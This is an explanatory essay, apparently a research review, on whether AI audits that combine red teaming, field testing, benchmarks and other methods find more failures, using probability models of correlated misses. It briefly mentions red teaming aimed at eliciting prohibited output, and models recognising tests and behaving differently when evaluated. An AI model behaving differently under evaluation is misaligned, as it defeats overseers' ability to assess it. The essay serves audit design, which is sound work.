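# Do audits that use more evaluation methods find more failures in deployed AI systems?

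## What an audit, a method and a failure are

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured examination against stated questions or criteria. Developers audit their own products, businesses audit the products they buy, and independent organisations and government institutes examine systems from outside. An auditor may give the system a prepared set of questions, hire people to attack it, watch ordinary customers use it or read the company's files, and many audits combine several of these methods. Whether a combination finds more failures than a single method depends on how the question is interpreted and on what people count as a method and as a failure.

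### Audits and evaluations

Bogen (2025) observed in *Assessing AI* that people sometimes use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably and sometimes treat them as quite distinct. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with relevant standards, policies or procedures. Insiders or an independent third party may carry it out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding audit for developers of the most capable systems, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify the company's safety and security claims.

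*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes the most useful distinction for counting methods. It separates an audit, a formalised process that an organisation carries out systematically, from the one or more evaluations within it, such as a benchmark or a user study. An evaluation method is a distinct way of producing evidence about a system, with its own inputs to the system, its own observers (the people or programs that examine the outputs) and its own criterion of failure.

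### The system and the model inside it

A supermarket might offer its customers a meal-planning chatbot. The chatbot uses a model that the supermarket rents from a developer. The model is the computer program that turns a customer's message into a reply. The supermarket adds written instructions about dietary restrictions, a tool that searches its recipe database, and a phone interface. The deployed system is the model and these additions together, in use by customers.

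Any layer can produce a failure. The model may suggest Worcestershire sauce, which usually contains anchovies, to a customer with a fish allergy. The instructions may omit religious diets, the recipe tool may return last year's ingredient list, and the interface may cut off a warning after the third line. A customer may mention an allergy on Monday and assume on Friday that the chatbot still has it on record. An auditor who examined the model alone would probably find only the first of these failures.

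*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives a similar example. Fabrication by a general-purpose model may be an invented historical fact, while in a customer-service chatbot it may be an invented refund policy, and a system that can take actions may then process the wrong refund. A high rank on a public model leaderboard therefore doesn't guarantee that a product built on the model is fit for deployment. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the underlying mistake of treating a part, such as one component in isolation, as enough to judge the whole. They include the company itself in the whole, along with its computing hardware and governance.

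### Failures and findings

A failure is behaviour of the system that breaches a stated requirement or causes harm, whether or not anyone has noticed it. In its report on a pilot evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology counts both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as violations (NIST, 2025). A meal planner therefore fails if it recommends barley soup, which contains gluten, to a customer with coeliac disease, and it also fails if it refuses to give that customer any recipe. The definition includes harm to cover cases for which nobody thought to write a requirement.

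A finding is a report that a failure exists. Some findings are false, as when a tester marks a safe recipe as dangerous, and some are duplicates, as when two testers report the same satay sauce. The count also depends on what the auditor treats as one failure. If the chatbot overlooks peanuts in satay, in pad thai and in a biscuit recipe, an auditor who counts dishes has three failures, while one who counts causes may have only one. Comparing two methods means little unless the auditors count the same way for both.

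### What auditors can do

Six families of method cover most of the practice.

In model testing, auditors run a prepared set of inputs through a model or a whole application and score the outputs, as benchmarks do. In a NIST pilot that applied several methods to the same systems, the prompts for a meal planner included a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, with variations for a vegetarian, someone with nut allergies and a coeliac patient. Auditors can repeat such a test at scale and use it to compare systems, but it doesn't show how a system handles situations outside the prepared set or what a person would do with the answer. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise certain tasks as tests and behave differently in them than they would in use.

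In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail, adapting the search as they go. NIST told its red teamers to get the meal planner to produce recipes with allergenic or otherwise prohibited ingredients, or to withhold food content that the user had requested. Red teaming shows how the system behaves under determined pressure, but not how often an ordinary customer would encounter the same behaviour. A red team that finds no failures also doesn't prove that the risk is low. Bengio and colleagues point out that the outcome can depend heavily on who is in the team, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

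In field testing, ordinary people use the system for realistic purposes. NIST's field testers planned a meal around their own restrictions or preferences, exchanged as many messages as they liked, and then answered a questionnaire that included how likely they were to prepare the meal. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that field testing can show evaluators how people interpret a system's output and adapt to it over repeated sessions. They consider the lack of this information the biggest gap in benchmarking. But field tests can easily miss rare failures and abuses that only a malicious user would attempt. Testers also cannot report errors they do not recognise. For example, someone unaware that most soy sauce contains wheat may give a dangerous recipe full marks.

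Once the system is on the market, its operator can monitor it by examining logs of real conversations and collecting users' reports. Singapore AISI recommends log analysis particularly for failures that appear only across a sequence of steps, and continued monitoring because behaviour may shift as integrations and usage change. This evidence comes from real use, but only after customers have encountered the failure. It is also incomplete, because conversation logs do not record what the customer ate and people do not report problems they have not noticed.

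Auditors can also review documents and interview staff instead of examining the outputs. Brundage and colleagues list governance records, training processes and staff interviews among the non-public material that auditors should receive. At the supermarket, an auditor might learn from an interview that nobody is responsible for keeping the allergen data current. Conversations with the chatbot would not reveal this fault until the data had gone out of date. An auditor cannot establish from documents that a safeguard works as its designers describe it.

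In the remaining family of methods, the auditor inspects the model's internals, the computations that lead from an input to an output. This is appealing because two models may give the same innocent answer for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues report that monitoring internal computations can detect deception efficiently, but that current techniques are not robust or reliable. The auditor needs unusual access to the model and learns nothing this way about the recipe database, the phone screen or the customer.

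### Counting methods

Counting six methods is only a convenience, because the total depends on how finely they are divided. NIST uses three levels of testing: model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to stress-test the system and try to induce risks, and field testing to examine the effects of regular use. Schwartz and colleagues divide red teaming further into expert, public and automated. If an audit includes model testing, field testing and all three kinds of red teaming, the same work counts as three methods under NIST's division, or five if each kind of red teaming is counted separately.

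A single label can also cover different methods. Bogen notes that red teaming to discover unforeseen harms requires a broad set of testers who are free to use the system in realistic scenarios, whereas red teaming to check a particular safeguard may call for specialists and a fixed protocol. As Bogen describes it, the first kind of red teaming has more in common with field testing than with the second kind.

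Methods should count as distinct if their inputs, observers or criteria for failure differ enough that they could miss different failures, whatever the methods are called. Auditors add a method to catch failures that the existing ones miss, so two procedures that are bound to miss the same failures should count as one method.

Two benchmarks are one method with a larger sample if each consists of several hundred single questions in English about nut allergies and the same answer key decides what counts as an error. Both benchmarks will miss a failure that arises only when the customer mentions the allergy early in a long conversation. If the second benchmark consisted of long conversations, or if a dietitian rather than an answer key graded the recipes, the rule would count two methods, even though both would still be called benchmarks.

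A red team that uses two styles of attack is harder to classify. Its members might first pretend to be chefs who need an unrestricted recipe, then split a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps. The inputs differ, and one style may well expose failures that the other can't. But changing tactics is part of red teaming, and the same people choose the attacks and judge the results throughout. It makes sense to count this as one method, unless the audit's design separates the styles so strictly that nobody working in one can move to the other.

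Two teams drawn from the same pool of testers and given the same instructions amount to more effort on one method. If everyone in the second team has coeliac disease, they may recognise errors that the first would miss, and in that case the teams count as different observers under the rule. Cases like this are a good reason to record people and procedures separately, as Staufer and colleagues do when they ask audit reports to state both who the auditors are and how they evaluated the system. Otherwise a reader may credit a new method with failures that were found because the people were new.

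The word "enough" in the rule leaves room for judgement. Auditors also have to apply the rule to the design of the methods before they look at the results. If they called two methods distinct only after seeing that each had found something the other missed, then "more methods find more failures" would be true by definition.

### Three claims

With the terms in place, the statement that audits with more methods find more failures turns out to cover three claims.

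1. The added-method claim: adding a method to an audit, with everything else kept, uncovers further failures.
2. The equal-effort claim: at a fixed budget, several methods uncover more failures than one.
3. The across-audits claim: among audits already carried out, those with more methods report failures more often.

A supermarket that has finished red teaming and is deciding whether to pay for a field test needs to know whether the added-method claim is true. If it has a fixed budget to divide among methods, it needs to know whether the equal-effort claim is true. Someone who reads published audits can check only the across-audits claim, which compares audits of different systems by different auditors. That claim could be false even if every added method was worthwhile, for instance if companies with unusually safe products commissioned the audits with the most methods.

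The added-method claim can be true while the equal-effort claim is false, as in this example with invented figures for the chatbot. Red teamers find 8 failures in their first 50 hours, 4 more in the next 50, and 2 more in the 50 after that, because they find the easy ones first. A field test takes 50 hours of staff time, and a smaller one would not be worth running. It finds 5 failures. The red teamers find 2 of these within their first 50 hours and never find the other 3.

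| Total budget | Red teaming alone | Red teaming plus the field test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 8 + 4 = 12 failures | 8 + 3 = 11 failures |
| 150 hours | 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 failures | 8 + 4 + 3 = 15 failures |

Suppose the supermarket's audit finds 12 failures in 100 hours of red teaming. Adding the field test raises the total to 15, so the added-method claim is true. But if the supermarket has only 100 hours in total, red teaming alone finds 12 failures and using both methods finds 11, so the equal-effort claim is false. With 150 hours in total, using both methods finds more failures than red teaming alone, so the equal-effort claim is true. Whether that claim is true can therefore depend on the total hours, even for the same system and the same two methods, and anyone who makes it should state the hours.

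The added-method claim is far harder to refute, for a reason that has little to do with AI. Let A be the set of failures that the existing methods find, and B the set that the new method finds. If the auditors keep everything, their total after the addition is

|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B \ A|,

where B \ A stands for the failures in B that are not in A. This number cannot be smaller than |A|, and it is larger as soon as the new method turns up a single failure that the others missed. In the chatbot's case A has 12 members and B has 5, with 2 in common, so the gain is 3.

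The argument assumes conditions that a real audit may not meet. The existing methods must keep the hours and access they had. The system must not change in the meantime, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its product. Every finding must also be true, because a false finding lengthens the list without adding a failure.

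Where these conditions hold, adding a method cannot lower the total number of failures found, and a gain of at least one failure is a low bar. The dispute is over how large the gain is and how many hours it takes. On the invented figures, the field test takes about 17 hours for each new failure. Red teaming takes 12.5 hours per failure in its second 50 hours and 25 in its third. With 100 hours in total, spending the last 50 on the field test therefore finds fewer failures than spending them on more red teaming, but with 150 hours it finds more. A count of failures also leaves out how serious they are. The 3 that only the field test finds could be trivial, or they could put a customer in hospital.

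## Why a second method can find what the first missed

Suppose the supermarket's meal planner forgets a nut allergy once a conversation passes ten messages. Red teamers may miss this because they open a new conversation for each attack, and field testers may miss it because many of them stop after five messages. Assume for illustration that each method has a 0.4 probability of missing the failure. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one method doesn't change the other's probability of missing, the probability that both miss is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding the field test to red teaming then raises the chance of finding the failure from 0.6 to 0.84.

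The same calculation works for any number of independent methods. If they miss the failure with probabilities m₁, m₂, …, mₖ, then

Pr[at least one finds it] = 1 − m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ.

The argument needs three premises. First, every added method must have some chance of finding the failure, because a method that is certain to miss it doesn't lower the combined probability of missing it. Staff interviews, for example, would add nothing if nobody on the staff knew of the fault. Second, the auditors must recognise the failure when a method reveals it. Third, the misses must be independent, which is the hardest premise to defend.

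### When misses coincide

Auditors do not know in advance which failures a system has, so it is more useful to ask about a failure picked at random from all those present. Let pA and pB be the probabilities that methods A and B miss it, and let ρ be the correlation between the two misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if the methods tend to miss the same failures, and negative if each tends to find what the other misses. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a proposal for grading the independence of audits of AI agents, start from the formula

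Pr[both miss] = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB)).

If two methods miss failures independently, the share of failures that both miss is pA·pB, the product of their miss rates. If their misses are correlated, the covariance of the misses is added to this product. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. For example, if each method misses 40% of failures, both miss 16% when ρ is 0, 28% when ρ is 0.5, and only 4% when ρ is −0.5. When ρ is 1, both miss the same 40%, so the second method finds no additional failures.

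The share of failures that both methods miss cannot exceed the share that the better method misses, however strongly their misses are correlated. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) uses this bound in its analysis of layered checks on AI agents.

### Why separate work does not make misses independent

Misses can be correlated even when the auditors never speak to one another. Suppose the chatbot has two failures. It recommends satay to a customer with a peanut allergy, and it recommends soy sauce containing wheat to a customer with coeliac disease. Any group of field testers misses the satay with probability 0.1 and the soy sauce with probability 0.9, so on average it misses half the failures. If two groups work separately and their misses are independent, both will miss a randomly picked failure with probability 0.25. But both miss the satay with probability 0.01 and the soy sauce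 with probability 0.81, which averages 0.41. The average is higher because a failure that one group misses is probably the soy sauce, which the other group will probably miss too.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analyzed this effect in systems where several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. For two programs, the probability that both fail exceeds the independent prediction by the variance of the difficulty across inputs. The satay and soy sauce have very different difficulties, so the excess is large, 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The excess is much smaller in Eckhardt and Lee's own example, which uses two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Both land tails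 with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

Even rare difficult inputs can greatly reduce the benefit of combining programs that are otherwise reliable. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution of difficulty in which an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If five such programs failed independently, a vote among them would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. With the assumed variation in difficulty, the factor was about 100. They had no data to estimate the real distribution.

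Knight and Leveson published data a year later in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and all 27 succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

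Some programmers had made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so drawing programmers from two universities had not prevented the overlap. They warned that the result might not extend to other applications, and they did not conclude that redundant programs were useless. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that diverse programs improve reliability but no agreement on how much.

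An audit method that misses a failure is like a program that fails on an input. But we can infer little about audits from the numbers in these studies, because an audit needs only one method to find the failure, while a majority vote needs more than half the programs to be right. The mechanism still applies to audits, because it requires only that some failures be harder to find than others.

### Methods that are strong on different failures

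Using different methods can reduce a positive correlation or even make it negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to teams that deliberately work in different ways, so that an input that is hard for one team may be easy for another. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the theory to people looking for faults in a single program, which is much closer to what auditors do.

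Methods A and B miss failure i with probabilities mA(i) and mB(i). If they work independently on any given failure, the expected share of failures that both miss is the average of mA(i)·mB(i) over all failures. If A is run twice instead, the expected share missed both times is the average of mA(i)². This is never below the square of A's average miss rate, and it is higher whenever some failures are harder for A to find than others. Combining A with B can leave a smaller share than the product of their average miss rates if failures that are hard for A tend to be easy for B.

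The equal-effort claim depends on this difference. Suppose half of the chatbot's failures are of type 1 and half are of type 2. One unit of effort on method A finds a type 1 failure with probability 0.5 and a type 2 failure with probability 0.05. For method B, these probabilities are reversed. An auditor with two units of effort must decide whether to use both on A or one on each method.

| Use of two units | Type 1 found | Type 2 found | Average |
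|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | 1 − 0.5² = 0.750 | 1 − 0.95² = 0.098 | 0.424 |
| A once, B once | 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525 | 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525 | 0.525 |
| A once, then a weak B that finds either type with probability 0.1 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.550 | 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145 | 0.348 |

The mix finds more failures than A alone when B is strong where A is weak, but fewer when B is weak everywhere, even though the weak B is twice as good as A on type 2. For a mix to find more failures at equal effort, the methods must be strong on different failures, and the difference must be large enough to make up for doing less work with the better method.

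The auditor should compare how many of the remaining failures each option would find. After one unit of A, half the type 1 failures and 95% of the type 2 failures remain. Another unit of A would find an additional 15% of all failures, a unit of the strong B 25%, and a unit of the weak B 7%. An all-purpose B would need to find each type with a probability of about 0.21 to match a second unit of A. That is lower than the average probability of 0.275 for A's first unit, so a method can be worse than A overall and still be the better choice for the next unit.

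The answer also depends on which failures the system has. If 90% of them were type 1, two units of A would find 68% of all failures, and the mix with the strong B would find 52.5%. Auditors usually don't know this proportion before the audit.

There is some protection against this ignorance. Unless A and B have the same miss probability on every failure, the average of (mA − mB)² is positive, and expanding the square gives

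average of mA·mB < ½ × (average of mA² + average of mB²).

Using one unit of each method therefore leaves fewer failures undetected, on average, than tossing a coin to decide whether to use A twice or B twice. Littlewood and colleagues show that if two units of A would do exactly as well as two units of B, the mix beats both. They also show that with more methods, under suitable assumptions of equal effectiveness, the best plan is to use all the available methods and spread the effort as evenly as possible. An auditor who knows that one method is much better has no guarantee that mixing is best, as the example with a weak B shows.

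They tried the model on data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students, trained half to check code by reading it and half to test programs by running them, and planted eight faults in each of two simulated programs. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. The two groups tended to miss different faults. For example, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another.

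Littlewood and colleagues used these rates to calculate the share of faults that pairs of people would miss: 24.4% for two checkers, 30.6% for two testers and 18.9% for one of each. If the two methods' misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have missed 20.6%. The mixed pair missed the fewest faults even though checkers individually missed fewer than testers. It also missed the fewest on each program separately, including one where the two methods' misses were slightly positively correlated. Negative correlation helps, but a mixed pair can miss fewer faults than two people using the same method even without it.

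This is good evidence that methods can complement one another, but weaker evidence of how much a second method would add to an audit. The figures for pairs were calculated from individual results, since nobody had a checker and a tester examine the same program in turn. The calculations also count each student's work as the same amount of effort, even if the actual effort differed. Finally, the experimenters planted only faults that both methods could in principle detect, whereas an audit method may be unable to detect some failures.

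The same data show that one tester and one checker can find slightly fewer faults than two testers, even when each method is better at finding different faults. Checkers missed 70% of the faults in code for certain sections of track, while testers missed 29%, but checkers did better than testers on other faults. The track-section faults made up a quarter of those planted. For a program in which they made up half, the calculation gives 19.2% of faults undetected after two testers and 19.4% after one tester and one checker.

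### Shared blind spots

A single cause can hide a failure from every method. Suppose the supermarket's allergen list omits sesame, and the benchmark's answer key, the red team's instructions and the dietitian who grades the field test all rely on that list. None of the three methods will count it as a failure when the assistant suggests hummus to a customer with a sesame allergy, and testing more conversations will not change that.

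Engineers describe such cases with a common-cause model, which Ghanem and Al-Bander trace to work on redundant safety systems in 1975 and apply to AI auditors. With probability γ, a shared cause makes all the methods miss the failure. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability q. The probability that k methods all miss is

γ + (1 − γ)q^k.

As k grows, q^k approaches zero but γ does not change. With γ = 0.3 and q = 0.2, one method misses with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The table compares adding more methods of this kind with adding fully independent methods that each miss with the same probability.

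| Number of methods | All miss, with the shared cause | All miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0.306 | 0.085 |
| Unlimited | 0.300 | 0 |

The first three methods provide almost all the benefit that methods of this kind can. To get the joint miss probability below 0.3, the auditors need a method whose misses have a different cause, and it does not have to be very good. Suppose they have customers with various allergies check ingredients against their own medical advice instead of the supermarket's list, and this misses 60% of failures independently of the other methods. Combining it with just one of the original methods lowers the joint miss probability to 0.44 × 0.6 = 0.264, which no number of methods that rely on the list could achieve.

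The people who review an audit's findings can also limit how many failures it catches. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the common-cause model to three AI agents whose answers go to a voting component, and notes that adding agents cannot reduce the system's failure rate below that of the voter. An audit has a similar limit if one reviewer decides which reports count as failures. If that reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of the true reports, the audit can catch at most 90% of the failures, however many methods it uses.

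It is hard to tell from two methods whether the joint miss rate has a real floor. Ghanem and Al-Bander infer a correlation of about 0.44 between reviewers from reported agreement among AI judges, and use it to compare two models of reviewers who each miss 10% of faults. In the common-cause model, nine reviewers jointly miss 4.64%, and adding more barely changes this. In a model like Eckhardt and Lee's, where difficulty varies continuously and no fault is impossible to find, nine reviewers jointly miss 0.94%, and the rate keeps falling as more are added. Both models give 4.94% for two reviewers and first differ at three, where the common-cause model gives 4.65% and the other gives 3.20%. A correlation between pairs of methods therefore sets only an upper limit on the size of the shared blind spot, which could be as small as zero.

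### How many independent methods a set is worth

A common way to express correlation is as an effective number of independent methods. Score each of n methods 1 if it misses a randomly picked failure and 0 if it finds it. If every method misses with probability p, each score has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance ρp(1 − p). The average of the n scores then has variance

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

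The average of n_eff independent scores would have variance p(1 − p)/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, three methods count as 1.5 independent ones and nine count as 1.8. As the number of methods grows, the equivalent number of independent methods approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here, but never reaches it.

This effective number measures how much information an average of the scores contains, not the chance that every method misses. In the common-cause example above, ρ is about 0.545, so an unlimited number of methods has an effective number of about 1.83. Using that number in the formula for independent methods would give a joint miss probability of 0.44^1.83, or about 0.22, which is below the floor of 0.3. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* avoids this problem by calculating how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate. By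 that measure, two methods in the common-cause example are equivalent to about 1.36 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are equivalent to less than 1.5.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also use the common-cause model to compare how well whole audits catch faults that an AI agent has itself missed. In the model, an internal team that audits with another agent from the same model family surfaces and reports 5.9% of such faults in the classes it can see. An external firm that uses a different vendor's model, a rule-based checker and tamper-evident records surfaces and reports at least 77.3%. Both percentages follow from parameters that Ghanem and Al-Bander declared, and nobody has measured either percentage in an audit.

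The 5.9% assumes that 90% of the same-family auditor's misses have a common cause and that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. Over the range of values the paper considers plausible for these two assumptions, the result varies from 2.0% to 15.7%. The paper cautions against quoting the figures as expected detection rates for any real system. The calculation supports the more limited point that an extra auditor adds little if it mostly shares the system's blind spots.

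Such assumptions are hard to replace with measurements because an ordinary audit cannot count the failures that all its methods missed. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes running the checks on a mix of known flaws and flawless cases and estimating, for each class of flaw, how often the checks miss the same one. A single overall figure could mislead because an automated checker's mistakes on memory errors may be independent of those made by the system that wrote the code, while both make the same mistakes about who is allowed to access what. For the meal planner, auditors would need separate estimates for hidden ingredients and for allergies forgotten in long conversations.

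## How the yield of several methods is compared with that of one

Researchers have four ways to compare several methods with one. They can apply every method to the same system and count the failures found by only one method and those found by more than one. They can plant known failures and measure the share that each method finds. They can assign testers at random to one method or a mix. They can also compare published audits. Software engineers and interface designers developed the first three designs decades ago and ran into most of the difficulties that auditors of AI systems now face.

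### What to count

Suppose the supermarket's red team spends 60 hours on the meal planner and finds 30 failures, while the field test takes 40 hours and finds 20. Ten failures appear on both lists, so the two methods find 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 distinct failures, of which 20 are unique to the red team and 10 to the field test. The overlap, which is the share of distinct failures found by more than one method, is 10/40, or 25%. The combined yield is 40 failures in 100 hours, or 0.4 per hour. If the field test follows the red team, its relevant yield counts only the new failures it finds, which is 10 in 40 hours, or 0.25 per hour.

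All of these numbers depend on how an auditor decides that two reports describe the same failure. Suppose a red teamer reports that the system recommended a satay containing peanuts to a customer with a peanut allergy, and a field tester reports the same problem with a noodle dish. An auditor who matches reports by ingredient and allergy gets the 10 shared failures above. A stricter auditor who also requires the same dish gets only 2. Neither list contains duplicates under either rule. A third auditor groups failures by cause, which reduces the red team's list to 10 causes and the field test's to 8, with 6 in common.

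| | Same ingredient and allergy | Same dish as well | Same cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distinct failures | 40 | 48 | 12 |
| Unique to the red team | 20 | 28 | 4 |
| Unique to the field test | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Overlap | 25% | 4% | 50% |
| Yield per hour | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The two methods look almost entirely complementary under the strict rule but half redundant under the rule about causes, even though the testers did the same work in every column. Auditors should therefore choose the rule before they see the results, and whoever applies it should not know which method produced which report.

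How researchers match problems has affected comparisons between methods. *Damaged Merchandise?* (Gray and Salzman, 1998), a review of experiments on methods for evaluating user interfaces, describes a case study by John and Mashyna. It compared user testing with a cognitive walkthrough, in which evaluators go through a task step by step and ask whether a user would know what to do. The walkthrough predicted 18 problems and user testing revealed 37, but only 2 were the same. John and Mashyna argued that researchers who sort problems into categories overestimate how well such methods work. For example, a prediction of trouble with one menu is counted as correct when users have trouble with a different menu.

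### Applying every method to one system

Jeffries, Miller and colleagues (1991), in *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World*, compared four ways of evaluating HP-VUE, a graphical interface to the UNIX operating system, before its release. Four interface specialists each studied it over two weeks and reported anything they expected, from experience, to cause trouble. A human factors professional ran user tests with six people who used PCs but didn't know UNIX. The participants spent about three hours learning the interface and two hours on ten set tasks. A team of three software engineers checked the interface against 62 design guidelines, and another team of three did a cognitive walkthrough.

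The evaluators filled in 268 problem reports on a common form. Jeffries and colleagues discarded 45 of them, for example because the problem lay in UNIX itself or because nobody could reproduce it. They then merged the duplicates within each group, which left 206 problems. Seven raters scored each problem's severity. The last column of the table divides the number of problems by the person-hours, including time spent learning the method and the interface.

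| Method | Problems | In the most severe third | Person-hours | Problems per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' review | 105 | 28 | 35 | 3.0 |
| User testing | 31 | 18 | 199 | 0.16 |
| Guidelines | 35 | 12 | 86 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive walkthrough | 35 | 9 | 43 | 0.81 |

The specialists seem to have by far the highest yield, although they also reported 52 of the least severe problems and user testing only 2. The recorded hours are also an uneven basis for comparison. The guidelines team spent 64 of its 86 hours getting to know HP-VUE, which the product's own developers would not have needed to do. Without those hours, its yield rises from 0.41 to about 1.6 problems per hour. By contrast, the user tester had already worked with the developers for months, and the table includes none of that time. The guidelines also account for only part of what the guidelines team found. The team recorded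 how it found 33 of its problems, and only 13 came from applying a guideline. The others turned up along the way or came from earlier experience with HP-VUE.

This design can test the added-method claim directly, because all the methods are applied to the same system, but researchers must match problems across methods to see what each one adds. Gray and Salzman point out that Jeffries and colleagues matched problems only within each group, so their total of 206 is not a count of distinct problems. If the specialists had found everything that the other groups found, there would be only 105 distinct problems. The study therefore doesn't show whether user testing, which took 199 hours, added 31 problems to the specialists' list or none.

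Karat, Campbell and Fiegel matched problems across methods in a 1992 experiment. Forty-eight participants evaluated two office software packages through user tests or walkthroughs, alone or in pairs. User testing revealed 21 significant problem areas that the walkthroughs missed, and the walkthroughs revealed 3 that user testing missed. Karat and her colleagues called the methods complementary, but Gray and Salzman, who reviewed the experiment, said that the numbers contradicted this. Adding either method to the other revealed more problem areas in this experiment, but adding user testing to walkthroughs gained seven times as many as adding walkthroughs to user testing.

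In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) used the same design on a much larger scale. They used four techniques to search for security weaknesses in OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. In two of the techniques, people attacked the system by hand, either following test cases written from a security standard or exploring freely. The other two used automated tools to either attack the running system or scan its source code for suspicious patterns. The work took four graduate students a combined eleven months full-time and twenty months part-time, and also used assignments from a large university course.

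Of the four techniques that Elder and colleagues compared, scanning the source code found the most vulnerabilities and free exploration found more severe ones, but each technique found some that the other three missed. The researchers concluded that an organisation that wants to find every vulnerability should use as many techniques as its resources allow.

That advice doesn't cover how to divide a fixed budget among methods. The manual techniques found at least about as many vulnerabilities per hour as the automated ones, whereas an earlier study by Austin and colleagues, on systems with fewer than 500,000 lines of code, had found the automated tools faster. A ranking by yield may therefore not hold for a different system. Elder and colleagues also found that different tools of the same kind reported different vulnerabilities. If only a new kind of method finds a vulnerability, that is therefore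 weak evidence that the new kind was necessary, because more testing with the old kind might have found it too. To test the equal-effort claim, somebody would have to spend as many extra hours on a method already in use as on the new one.

### The trouble with ranking methods

Gray and Salzman reviewed five influential interface experiments, including the HP-VUE study, and concluded that most could not support their claims about which method was better, mainly because the conditions compared differed in much more than the method. In the HP-VUE study, specialists reviewed the interface, while software engineers applied the guidelines, one of whom had 40 hours of experience with it and another 20. The specialists worked at their own pace for two weeks, while each user test was a single session of training and tasks. The people who rated severity could tell which reports came from user tests,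 because these contained phrases such as "users had trouble". Jeffries and colleagues themselves suspected that this had raised those reports' scores.

The groups were also very small. Three engineers who work as a team produce one result, so the four HP-VUE groups amounted to four independent evaluations by specialists and one by each of the other methods. Evaluators differ considerably even when they use the same method, and one unusually good or bad evaluator, whom Gray and Salzman call a "Wildcard", could have decided the ranking. Gray and Salzman found the same weakness in an experiment that used three people per group because earlier research had recommended three evaluators for finding problems. Three people may well be enough to find problems in an interface, but showing that one method finds more than another is a different task.

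Gray and Salzman's most serious objection is that most of these experiments counted anything an evaluator named as a problem, so a method could score higher by raising more false alarms. They knew of only one attempt to check a list of named problems against users' performance. In that study, R. W. Bailey and colleagues built several versions of a system called MANTEL. One version fixed all 29 problems that evaluators had named, while another fixed only two problems that had come up in user tests. Performance improved after those two repairs, but the version with all 29 repairs was no better. A second experiment, with a graphical interface and 43 named problems, gave the same result. Gray and Salzman took this as a sign that evaluators may name many more false alarms than real problems, although they worried that total time on the tasks was too crude a measure to register every improvement.

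Nielsen, who developed the form of specialist review that these experiments tested, had already replied to this kind of argument. In one study, user tests confirmed 17 of the 40 core problems that evaluators had named. Nielsen maintained that the other 23 could still be real, because the people in the tests might not have been the kind who would run into them. That seems right, since a field test in which nobody has coeliac disease cannot rule out a failure involving gluten in the meal planner. But the argument shows only that the 23 problems might be real, and somebody still has to verify them before they count in a method's favour.

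Jeffries and colleagues had defended their design in advance as realistic. They wanted the conditions of an actual product evaluation, including the shortage of people and time, and thought their evaluations were typical. Gray and Salzman agreed that the study would have made a useful case study of the choices facing one company, but objected to presenting it as an experiment on methods. An anonymous reviewer of Gray and Salzman's paper protested that they were treating practical advice in the discussion sections as if it were a scientific conclusion. Gray and Salzman answered that researchers may offer advice from experience if they label it as such.

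These objections apply most strongly to claims that one method is better than another. They apply less to the finding that user testing revealed 21 problem areas the walkthroughs missed, which holds regardless of why the walkthroughs missed them. But if the cause was the people who did the walkthroughs rather than the procedure, auditors could have made the same gain by hiring different people.

### Planting known failures

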